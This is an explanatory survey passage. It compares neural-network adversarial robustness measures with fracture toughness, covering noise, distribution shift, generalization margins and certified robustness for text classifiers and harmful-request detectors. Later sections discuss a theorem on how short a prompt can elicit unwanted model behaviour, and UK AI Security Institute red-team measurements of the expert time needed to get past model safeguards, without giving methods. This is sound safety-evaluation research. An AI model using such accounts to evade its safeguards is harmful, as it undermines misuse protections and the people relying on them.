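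The fit is worse for single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues report a predicted distance of 0.081 and an actual error at 0.159. Their noise figures for this image imply a distance of 0.115, which is still too short. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the class "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and the search found an error of that class at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at only 0.024. With a flat boundary that close, the model would misclassify 38 per cent of noisy copies at the noise level used, so the boundary near this error is probably far from flat.

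The relation does not hold for an adversarially trained MNIST network. At σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2 per cent of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. The robust network appears to have learned to compare each pixel value with a threshold, which protects it against small ℓ∞ changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

For every classifier, a large median distance to the nearest error implies a low error rate under Gaussian noise, if the distance is measured from the noisy copies instead of the original image. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, this median distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate on the noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. So if at least half of the noisy copies are 0.23 or more from any error at σ = 0.1,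 the error rate cannot exceed about 1 per cent. To use this as a guarantee, a tester would need a proven lower bound on those distances, because a search may miss closer errors.

Testing accuracy under noise is also a partial check for gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The test uses no gradients, so masking them cannot affect the result. But a network can fail the test without masking its gradients, as the MNIST network does worse in noise even though its ℓ∞ robustness is real.

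### Other kinds of image damage

The prediction does not hold for every accidental change. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three networks in the same study classified correctly, averaged over five levels of severity. The second column covers every kind of damage in the benchmark except Gaussian noise.

| Training | All kinds | Speckle noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
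|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| On noisy images, σ = 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.1 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training increased the minimum distance and made the network much more robust to noise and glass blur, but it made the network worse in fog and at low contrast. Choosing the network with the larger distance would therefore have been a mistake for driving in fog.

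Small details of the test can also matter more than the type of damage. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images correctly classified 57 per cent of images with severe Gaussian noise. Saving the same noisy images as compressed JPEG files lowered this to 10 per cent, although a person can barely see the difference.

### Photographs from new sources

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial changes to existing images, such as added noise or fog, predicts robustness to natural distribution shifts. A natural shift comes from differences in unedited images, as when someone collects new photographs of the same classes in a different way.

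They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. More accurate networks usually do better on new photographs too. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure, accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly for networks without special robustness training. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

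where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new set that ordinary networks with the same acc₁ would have. If ordinary networks that score 75 per cent on the old set score 63 on the new one, a network that scores 75 and 66 has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Robustness to ℓp attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of −0.05. Robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The attack measure was an average over four small perturbation limits, two in ℓ∞ and two in ℓ2, rather than a distance for each image. Both come from the same robustness curves, so the distance is unlikely to predict much better.

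There were exceptions. Taori and colleagues scored each network on its worst frame from short runs of nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. This is the natural shift most like a small perturbation, so a link with the distance makes sense. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones on the worst frames of the first dataset, because they started from a lower accuracy. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without adversarial training.

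A larger distance can also go with worse results than accuracy alone would predict. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports tests of 20 adversarially trained ResNets, covering two network sizes, two norms and five perturbation limits. Their accuracy fell further than their standard accuracy implied on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, but not on artificially corrupted images. The paper attributes this to adversarial training making networks rely more on clues such as the background, which help only when objects appear in their usual settings.

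More varied training data helped most consistently in Taori's tests, but the gains were small. The best network lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, and one network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data gained nothing. Later work on larger models also suggests that more varied data helps. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy under many natural shifts rises linearly with standard accuracy, whereas ℓ∞ robustness does not. It suggests pre-training on other data as a promising way to improve on the trend, citing CLIP, a family of networks trained on images paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the features these networks learn transfer better to other datasets than those of other networks with similar ImageNet accuracy.

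Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the metrics used to find adversarial examples and the changes that occur naturally. A photograph of a new dog is not a perturbed training image, so its ℓ2 distance from any training image means little.

### Predicting test accuracy from the training images

A more modest use of the distance would be to predict how well a network does on new images from the same source. Most networks are less accurate on these test images than on their training images, and the difference is called the generalization gap. If inputs far from the boundary are safe from small changes, networks whose training images are far from the boundary might also have a smaller gap.

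In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) predicted the generalization gap very well from distances of this kind. They estimated each training image's distance to the boundary by dividing the logit margin by its slope, as in the linear formula. They did this at the input and at three layers inside the network, where the distance is between lists of internal values instead of images. They then corrected for each layer's scale, summarized each of the four sets of distances by five numbers, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

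On networks left out of the fit, the formula explained 90 per cent of the variation in the gap among 216 simple CIFAR-10 networks, 81 per cent among 216 ResNets for CIFAR-10, and 96 per cent among 324 ResNets for CIFAR-100. The distances inside the network were essential to this result. A rival measure based only on the slope at the input did worse on left-out networks than guessing the average gap. In one comparison, a network with 85 per cent test accuracy had slightly smaller input distances than one with 55 per cent, but larger internal ones.

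The formula also can't predict a network's gap until it has been fitted to the test results of many similar networks, which is as if engineers had to break hundreds of wings to find the formula for K.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, pointed out two further weaknesses of that study. Its networks all had the same depth, and they differed in training error, which can itself reveal the gap. For their own study, Jiang and colleagues trained about 2,200 CIFAR-10 networks, varying seven training and design choices with three options each, and stopped training at the same level of error. They compared some 40 measures by Kendall's τ, the rank correlation used earlier for margins. The results held up in repeat runs that brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

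The logit margin at the output had a τ of only 0.12, so it ordered 56 per cent of pairs correctly. The best sharpness measure, based on how much the weights can change before the training error rises, had a τ of 0.48. A measure based on the product of the layers' stretch factors, the usual upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, had a τ of −0.54, so networks with a larger value tended to generalize better. This is a problem for the comparison with toughness, because the Lipschitz constant was the closest counterpart of K_IC.

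Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) give the most direct test of the minimum distance itself in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. They used 550 networks from a competition that Jiang, Foret and colleagues organized to find better predictors of generalization (*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). For each network, they averaged the estimated ℓ2 distance over up to 5,000 training images. They then compared the networks' ranking by average distance with their ranking by test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's τ between the two rankings for each of the eight groups of networks. CINIC-10 is a larger image dataset related to CIFAR-10, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

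| Images | Ordinary distance | Distance along the data's main directions | Distance at the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, first group | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, second group | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Pets | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
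| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The ordinary distance is a poor predictor, and in two groups the networks with larger distances were slightly less accurate. Mouton and colleagues argue that the nearest boundary point usually lies in a direction in which real images never vary. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image, so a boundary reached only by brightening them has no effect on test accuracy. They therefore restricted the search to the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, which nearly tripled the average τ.

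The restricted distance is the best evidence that some distance to the boundary carries information about untested inputs. However, it differs from the distance an attacker exploits, and it depends on the dataset that supplies the directions. It also does not fully account for network design. In the first CIFAR-10 group, the relation between distance and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that even the ordinary distance predicts test accuracy when networks differ only in the width of their layers.

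Newer comparisons give more reasons for caution. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) shows that many measures computed on trained networks change drastically when test accuracy hardly does. One example is the path norm, which measures the combined size of a network's weights and is often divided by the margin. For a ResNet-50 trained on small samples of Fashion-MNIST, switching to another common training algorithm reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1. A laboratory could not use a toughness test whose result changed a millionfold with the choice of furnace while the steel stayed equally strong. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a suitable pair of measures, one for sharpness and one for complexity, explains generalization well in a range of settings. Some failures remained, and it is unclear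 whether better measurements or additional factors would remove them.

### What load does a network meet?

Predicting failure requires knowing the load, even with a perfect measure of resistance. In fracture mechanics, an engineer can calculate the load on a crack, K, without knowing the material's toughness.

A similar calculation predicts failures under random noise. Engineers can measure the standard deviation σ of a camera's noise and the network's distances separately. Where boundaries are nearly flat, an image at distance d fails with probability Φ(−d/σ), and the average of these probabilities over typical images is the expected failure rate. Suppose a tenth of the images are at distance 0.1 and the rest at 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the network should fail on 1.6 per cent of noisy images, nearly all of them from the tenth at distance 0.1. If poor light doubles σ, the rate rises to 3.6 per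 cent.

Engineers can often estimate how frequent and severe other accidental changes will be, for example by recording how dirty a lens gets over a winter. But they have no formula that combines such a record with the minimum distance, so they have to apply the changes to test images and count the errors. This is useful, but it means testing the network under the expected load, which a toughness value is meant to make unnecessary.

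An attacker who can make any change up to ε, in the norm used for the measurement, can make the network fail on exactly those images whose distance is at most ε. In the example, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can make the network fail on every image. Noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on only 1.6 per cent, although in a 224 × 224 image it is about 78 times as long as the attacker's largest change. The prediction for the attacker is exact only because the distance is defined that way. Neither the camera nor the task determines ε, and the usual limit of 8/255 is a convention among researchers.

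The load in an adversarial attack depends on the material, which here is the network. A gust of wind loads a wing in the same way whether or not the wing is cracked, and it isn't aimed at the weakest rivet. An attack usually follows the gradients of the particular network, so a different network would receive a different perturbation. The attacker can also choose which image to alter.

Safety engineers can handle loads they cannot predict by specifying the worst challenges from the environment that a system must withstand. The nuclear industry calls this a "design basis", and the financial sector does the same for threats, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. A stated threat model could serve this purpose for a network. Someone would have to justify the chosen ε by what attackers can do in that application, and the distance could then show whether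 the network withstands perturbations of that size. For general-purpose models, however, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the environment of use is typically unknown. Without knowing it, there is no basis for choosing ε.

### What assurance practice asks for

Assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. International standards already treat the robustness of neural networks as part of this work. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is devoted to robustness, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. Awadid and Robert report in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* that the first part of the series defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. This definition is much broader than resistance to small perturbations.

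Awadid and Robert describe a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI in industry. Its requirement specifies a perturbation intensity and the largest acceptable change in the network's behaviour at that intensity. Engineers apply the perturbation to a test set and compare the results with those on the original images. If the change is slightly too large, they can reduce the intensity until the change is acceptable. This gives the intensity the network can withstand, much like reading a robustness curve at a fixed share of failures. Whether that intensity is enough depends on the conditions of use.

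The programme's tools include DeepFool, but many of the perturbations reproduce physical effects that a deployed system might meet, such as blur from camera vibration and lines of dead pixels from a failing sensor. The procedure also allows for formal proofs, though Awadid and Robert note that these may not be feasible for some models. Companies have tried the sampling procedure on tasks such as inspecting welds, but the results are confidential, so there is no public evidence of how well it predicted failures in service.

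A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment, and robustness is only one piece of the evidence for it. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence about a model's performance and robustness is meaningful for safety only when it is linked to requirements that come from specific hazards. One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard is that it could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high, so the technical requirement is to train the model to avoid that recommendation. An average perturbation distance over all patients would not address this hazard unless someone showed how small errors in a patient's data could lead to it.

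Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on tests of the finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because test aircraft didn't crash, and that tests such as firing birds at engines are one step among many. Fracture toughness fits this pattern because designers use it to choose an alloy and set inspection intervals long before the aircraft flies. A network's minimum perturbation distance can be measured only after training, when most of the decisions have been made.

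Civil aviation shows that measuring a property of a material or component is far from establishing safety. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. All software is expected to follow good coding practice, just as every part is expected to be made of good metal, and they find that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns this kind of general quality. They also report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from wrong or incomplete requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. A reliable minimum distance would help engineers check that a network withstands the perturbations listed in its requirements,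 but not decide which perturbations the requirements should include.

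## Why open-ended text has no agreed radius

Minimum adversarial distance is meaningful for image classifiers because an image is a list of numbers, a small change to it usually doesn't change its correct class, and the classifier's decision either changes or stays the same. All three conditions are doubtful for language models, which generate text in reply to text.

Brau and colleagues define robustness within a radius for any inputs that have a distance between them. Using this definition requires choosing a distance, which determines which changes count as small. The correct answer must also stay the same throughout the radius, because a certificate only proves that the model's answer does not change, even if that answer is wrong. Finally, failure must be clearly defined, as it is for a classifier, where it means a change of class.

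### Where language strains the definition

Adding one word to "The bridge is safe" gives "The bridge is not safe", which reverses the correct answer to whether traffic may cross. Rewording the original as "Engineers found nothing wrong with the crossing" replaces almost every word but keeps much the same meaning, so the answer can stay the same.

What counts as failure is also unclear. A request for a dinner recipe has thousands of good answers, and a language model may give a different one each time, so a changed reply is not in itself an error. Someone has to judge whether the new reply is acceptable, and it may be only partly acceptable.

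A radius also has to be measured from a starting point. For an altered photograph of a road sign, that is the original photograph. But a chatbot's user writes the whole prompt, so there is no unaltered version. A tester can measure from a plainly worded request, but users don't have to stay near it.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) measures how much a model's output changes rather than whether it fails. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Maloyan compares these probabilities before and after a small change to the prompt, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum. This suits models that write step by step, but it measures wording as well as meaning. If a model is certain to begin with "Yes" after one prompt and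 "Certainly" after another, the divergence at that step is at its maximum, although the answer is the same. The measure still requires a definition of a small change to the prompt.

### Three candidate distances

The simplest distance counts substituted tokens, like the ℓ0 count of changed pixels. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Embedding distance uses a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. All three can place a sentence closer to one with a different meaning than to one with the same meaning. The numbers in brackets are distances from the original, with each word counted as one token.

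| Distance | Original | Closer, but with another meaning | Farther, but with nearly the same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token substitutions | Take the tablets before meals. | Take the tablets after meals. (1) | Take the pills before eating. (2) |
| Edit distance | The shop is now open. | The shop is not open. (1) | The store is now open. (3) |
| Embedding distance | The film was good. | The film was not good. | I would happily watch it again. |

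Token substitution is also limited to comparing texts of equal length, so it gives no distance between a sentence and the same sentence with "not" inserted. Edit distance handles insertions and works well for typing errors, but it depends on spelling, so "now" and "not" are only one letter apart despite their different meanings.

Embedding distance comes closest to measuring meaning. The last row of the table is less certain than the others because the result depends on the embedding network, but many such networks place a sentence near its negation because the two share a topic and almost all their words. Like the learned image distances, embedding distance also relies on a second network, which an attacker may be able to fool. Perturbing a language model's internal activations would avoid having to choose a text distance, because activations are lists of numbers, but a user cannot do this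 by typing.

Even near-synonyms can change the answer. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change a language model's judgement of whether the sentence is positive. They treat this as a weakness of the model, but "polite" is fainter praise, and a careful reader might change their judgement too.

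### Narrow tasks with usable radii

These objections are much weaker when the task is narrow. A program that sorts news stories by topic has a short list of possible answers, and few small changes to a story alter its topic. "The minister resigned" and "The minister did not resign" both belong under politics. Researchers who certify text classifiers can therefore reasonably claim that such tasks have usable radii.

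Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify classifiers with the same division of margin by Lipschitz constant that works for images. Their method, LipsLev, applies to convolutional networks that read text character by character. If one edit can change the margin between two classes by at most G, then no number of edits up to

k = m / G, rounded down

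can change the decision, where m is the margin. With a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, the network withstands any two edits.

They multiply three factors to find G. The first is the largest effect that one edit can have on the network's first list of numbers. Each character is represented there by a vector, so this effect is the length of the longest vector for an insertion or deletion, and the greatest distance between two vectors for a replacement. The second factor is the product of the layers' maximum stretches, and the third is the size of the difference between the last layer's weights for the two classes. Measuring a layer's stretch requires a distance between sequences of vectors, so they extend edit distance to allow insertions and deletions in such sequences.

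LipsLev trains networks to keep their Lipschitz constant at 1. On AG-News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, it classified 38.80 per cent of texts correctly with a certificate against any single edit, and 13.93 per cent against any two. Each proof takes one run of the network and is four to seven orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. The guarantee is exact and covers insertions and deletions. But two typing errors are a very small perturbation for a news story, and the method does not yet extend to language models.

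CluCERT does apply to language models, because it uses a vote like that of randomized smoothing. It makes 1,000 variants of a text by keeping a random set of s of its n words and replacing the others with synonyms. A language model classifies the variants, and the most common answer wins. An attacker who changes d words can affect only those variants that keep at least one of them, and the share of such variants is

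Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Suppose that a text has ten words and each variant keeps two. Changing one word affects 20 per cent of the variants, and changing two affects 38 per cent. In the worst case every affected vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must exceed twice Δ, which is 40 points for one changed word and 76 for two. Three changed words would require a lead of more than 100 points, so no certificate is possible. Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning.

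With ChatGPT-3.5 as the language model, the average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG-News, 1.58 on SST-2 (film reviews labelled positive or negative), and 1.16 on GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The ranking fits the argument about narrow tasks, because a news topic depends on many words while the verdict of a short review can depend on one. Wang and colleagues suggest that SST-2 has smaller radii because its texts are short and rely on a few emotional words.

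The figures need three qualifications. CluCERT first shortens each text to its most informative words and computes the radius on the shortened text, so the radius may not cover a change to the original that alters which words remain. The method also counts only the votes in the largest cluster of similar variants, although Wang and colleagues derive the bound for all the variants together. For the mathematical problems, a guarantee against every substitution would be undesirable, because it would cover changing "three apples" to "four apples", which makes the old answer wrong.

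The radius also varies widely between texts. On SST-2, its standard deviation was as large as its average. A user of such a classifier can certify each text separately but cannot treat 1.58 as a constant of the model.

### Certifying a detector of harmful requests

One attempt to certify the safety of a language model also depends on narrowing the task. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to decide whether a request is harmful. The detector answers yes or no, so failure can be clearly defined as no longer flagging a harmful request.

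They make the detector certifiable by adding noise. In one version, each token of the request becomes a blank with probability q. The system judges many noised copies and flags the request if the share judged harmful is at least a threshold t. Suppose that an altered request differs from the original in d tokens. With probability q^d, the blanks cover all d of them, and then the noised copies of the two requests are identical. The share judged harmful can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^d, from p to no less than

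p − (1 − q^d)

and the certificate holds for d substitutions if this is at least t.

Chen and colleagues set q to 0.1 and t to 0.000046, so the detector flags a request if as few as one in about 22,000 noised copies looks harmful. Certifying two substitutions requires at least 99.005 per cent of the original request's noised copies to look harmful, and certifying four requires at least 99.995 per cent. Five substitutions cannot be certified, because the share would have to exceed 100 per cent.

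The table gives the average certified number of substitutions for 50 harmful requests from a public test set. The second kind of noise replaces a token with another token chosen at random. It requires a longer calculation but gives similar results.

| Detector | Blanks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

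Under this formula, the result also depends heavily on the threshold. With t = 0.1 and q = 0.1, certifying even one substitution with blanks would require every possible noised copy to look harmful, which no finite sample can establish. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six test configurations, the average radius fell to zero for both kinds of noise, even though the detectors and requests had not changed. A very low threshold, however, risks flagging harmless requests as well. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold by checking it on a set of harmless prompts, but they do not offer that check as an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

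The number of noised copies per request matters less. Cutting it from a million to 10,000 lowered the average radius in those configurations from about 1.6 to 1.4.

A certified detector does not make the whole system safe. To certify a chatbot's replies in the same way, a tester would need a reliable judge of every reply the model might give. Chen and colleagues describe this approach but expect practical certificates to be difficult to achieve. Their guarantees also do not cover insertions, such as an added "not", or deletions.

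A large radius can be a bad sign. In another test, Chen and colleagues added noise only after the first ten tokens of the request. When the noise replaced every token after the tenth, the certified radius became infinite because the decision no longer depended on those tokens.

### The semantic limit

An average of 2.02 substitutions sounds small, but Chen and colleagues argue that a correct detector could not do much better on these requests. Let K(x) be the smallest number of tokens whose removal eliminates the harmful meaning of request x. By definition, some change to K(x) tokens turns the request into one that is no longer harmful. The correct answer there is "harmless", so the radius within which the correct answer stays "harmful" cannot reach K(x). Token counts are whole numbers, and the limit is therefore

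radius ≤ K(x) − 1

If a request is harmful only because it names both an action and a target, and removing both makes it harmless, then K(x) = 2 and the limit is 1.

Chen and colleagues estimated K(x) by hand for each of the 50 requests. The average limit was 2.12, just above the 2.02 certified for GPT-4o. K(x) − 1 plays the same role for text as ε*(x), the smallest change that alters people's labels, plays for images. A detector can exceed the limit only by continuing to flag requests that are no longer harmful. Both figures are averages, so they do not show whether this happened on some requests.

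The estimate of 2.12 may be too high. Replacing "steal" with "wash" in "How do I steal a car?" makes the question harmless, so K(x) is 1 and the limit is 0. An average limit of 2.12 means the annotators thought a typical request would stay harmful until about three tokens were removed. That judgment depends on how suspicious they found the remaining words, and the annotators were the researchers themselves.

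The limit also changes when the meaning stays the same. Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times in one prompt and used blanks to certify a Llama-3-8B detector.

| Copies of the request | Certified, q = 0.1 | Certified, q = 0.25 | Semantic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 14.60 |

Anyone removing the harmful meaning must now remove it from every copy, so the limit for n copies becomes nK(x) − 1. For five copies and an average K(x) of 3.12, the limit is 14.6, nearly seven times the limit for one copy, although a person reading the prompt would see the same request five times.

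The certified radius stops growing much earlier. For the threshold used, the formula caps it at four substitutions when q = 0.1 and seven when q = 0.25, and the measured averages are close to these limits. For long prompts, the certificate therefore depends mainly on the tester's choice of noise and threshold. Unlike K_IC, which varies only slightly with specimen size, the radius depends on how many times a sentence is repeated.

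### How much text makes a behaviour reachable

Prompt length is one replacement for distance. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) calculate a length at which some prompt can make a language model show an unwanted behaviour. The calculation needs no original prompt and no measure of similarity between texts.

They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources:

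P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A prompt shifts the weights as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses, so text that P₋ is more likely than P₊ to produce raises the weight of P₋. If the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of P₋ to P₊ averages at least β per sentence, each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by at least about e^β on average, and the odds become even within roughly (1/β) log(1/α) sentences.

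The theorem makes this precise. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and P₋ never averages above some negative value γ, whatever the prompt. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

n = (1/β) [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

For models of the Llama 2 family and behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 18 and β is 6, P₋ starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, but the odds are even after three sentences. For ε = 0.1 the formula gives 3.6, so four sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 1.15 sentences, because the required length depends on the logarithm of α.

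A standing instruction to behave well, placed before the user's prompt, also increases the guaranteed length, roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. Generating 100 replies and keeping the best adds (log 100)/β to the guaranteed length, or 0.77 sentences in the example. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, the estimated length was three sentences, close to where the model's behaviour changed, and a standing instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

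This is the text result that most resembles the calculation of a critical crack length, since two constants of the model and the behaviour give the length at which failure becomes possible. The resemblance is limited because n is only an upper bound on that length. Shorter prompts may also work, so n = 4 does not mean that three sentences are safe. A designer needs a lower bound to know what the model withstands.

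The theorem's assumptions are also open to objection. Anyone can, in principle, divide a model's output into a good and a bad part, so the theorem also requires that the bad part behave badly after every prompt and stay distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a second model, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in for P₋, so their estimates of α and β describe that pair of models. They also score single sentences, but the harm in a long reply may come from the reply as a whole. The theorem also assumes that the model has fixed weights and no separate filter on its input or output, but many deployed systems have such filters.

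Training a model to behave well may not increase n either. The estimated β was about five times as large in the chat model after this training as before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which have opposite effects on n. If log(1/α) rose from 6 to 18 while β rose from 1.2 to 6, the odds would become even after three sentences instead of five.

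### Expert effort

Evaluators of deployed systems use another replacement for the radius, the time experts need to make the safeguards fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found a general way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the second's.

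Measuring the effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards avoids the difficulties of defining a radius. Testers do not need an original prompt or a way to measure the distance between prompts, and failure is clearly defined. The institute counts a bypass as successful when it works across a range of prohibited requests and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

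But effort measures a whole defended system, including any separate programs that monitor its input and output. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (the experts who play the attacker), reports that bypassing one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to bypass than closed ones. Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models, and the institute found almost no correlation between capability and resistance (R² = 0.097). A tester could report a separate time for each category of request, but the times would apply only to the safeguards in place on the day of the test.

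The UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The comparison covers two systems in one of the best-defended categories, so this description is too general. The times also depend on who does the testing. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and two experts may also differ.

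Measured effort falls as methods improve, even if the system stays the same. The 10-minute result was quick because a publicly known weakness still worked, and it excludes the time others spent finding that weakness. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems and replaces hours of expert work. This makes newer figures hard to compare with older ones. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the earlier 7 hours, but the request was of a different kind and the tools may have been better.

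The toughness of a steel does not fall as laboratories get better at breaking it, but the measured distance for a neural network can fall as searches improve. A certificate can limit that fall for an image classifier, but nobody can prove that a bypass in open-ended text will always take at least five hours.

Effort can still help to predict failures, because attackers have limited time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could do this. A red team tries to obtain answers to hazardous requests, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. The developer then combines this curve with an estimate of how long people with harmful aims would keep trying. If the answers they need take seven hours to obtain, and one in ten would try for that long, about 10 per cent would succeed. If a new method cuts the time to one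 hour, and six in ten would try for an hour, about 60 per cent would succeed, even though the model is unchanged.

In this calculation, effort is the resistance and the attackers' patience is the load, so both have the same unit. The safety case assumes that the assistant affects the risk only through the time people must spend. It also needs an estimate of how long real attackers would persist, which cannot be obtained from the red team's measurements.

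## Quantities that stay nearly the same from one network to another

The minimum adversarial distance varies with the norm, the data and the training. The best remaining argument for a constant like fracture toughness is based on related quantities that vary less, or that vary according to a known rule.

A quantity may stay nearly the same from one network to another because of the input's dimension (the number of values it contains) rather than the networks themselves. In that case, it will be similar for almost any network and cannot distinguish a tough one from a fragile one. A counterpart of fracture toughness, K_IC, has to differ between networks but stay the same across tests of one network.

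### Distance and input size

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved how the distance depends on dimension in untrained networks. Their networks have very wide layers and random, normally distributed weights, and choose between two classes by the sign of a single score. A network's scores at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.

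The boundary can lie within an ℓ1 distance r of an input x only if some perturbation of size at most r brings the score to zero. The typical size of the score grows at least in proportion to ‖x‖₂, while the largest change such a perturbation can cause grows in proportion to r, apart from logarithmic factors. For a normally distributed score, the probability of being within a small fraction of its typical size from zero is proportional to that fraction. The probability that the boundary is within r of x is therefore at most about r/‖x‖₂, times a logarithmic factor.

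For an input with d values of typical size 1, this gives the following scaling.

| Norm | Size of the input | Distance to the boundary | Ratio |
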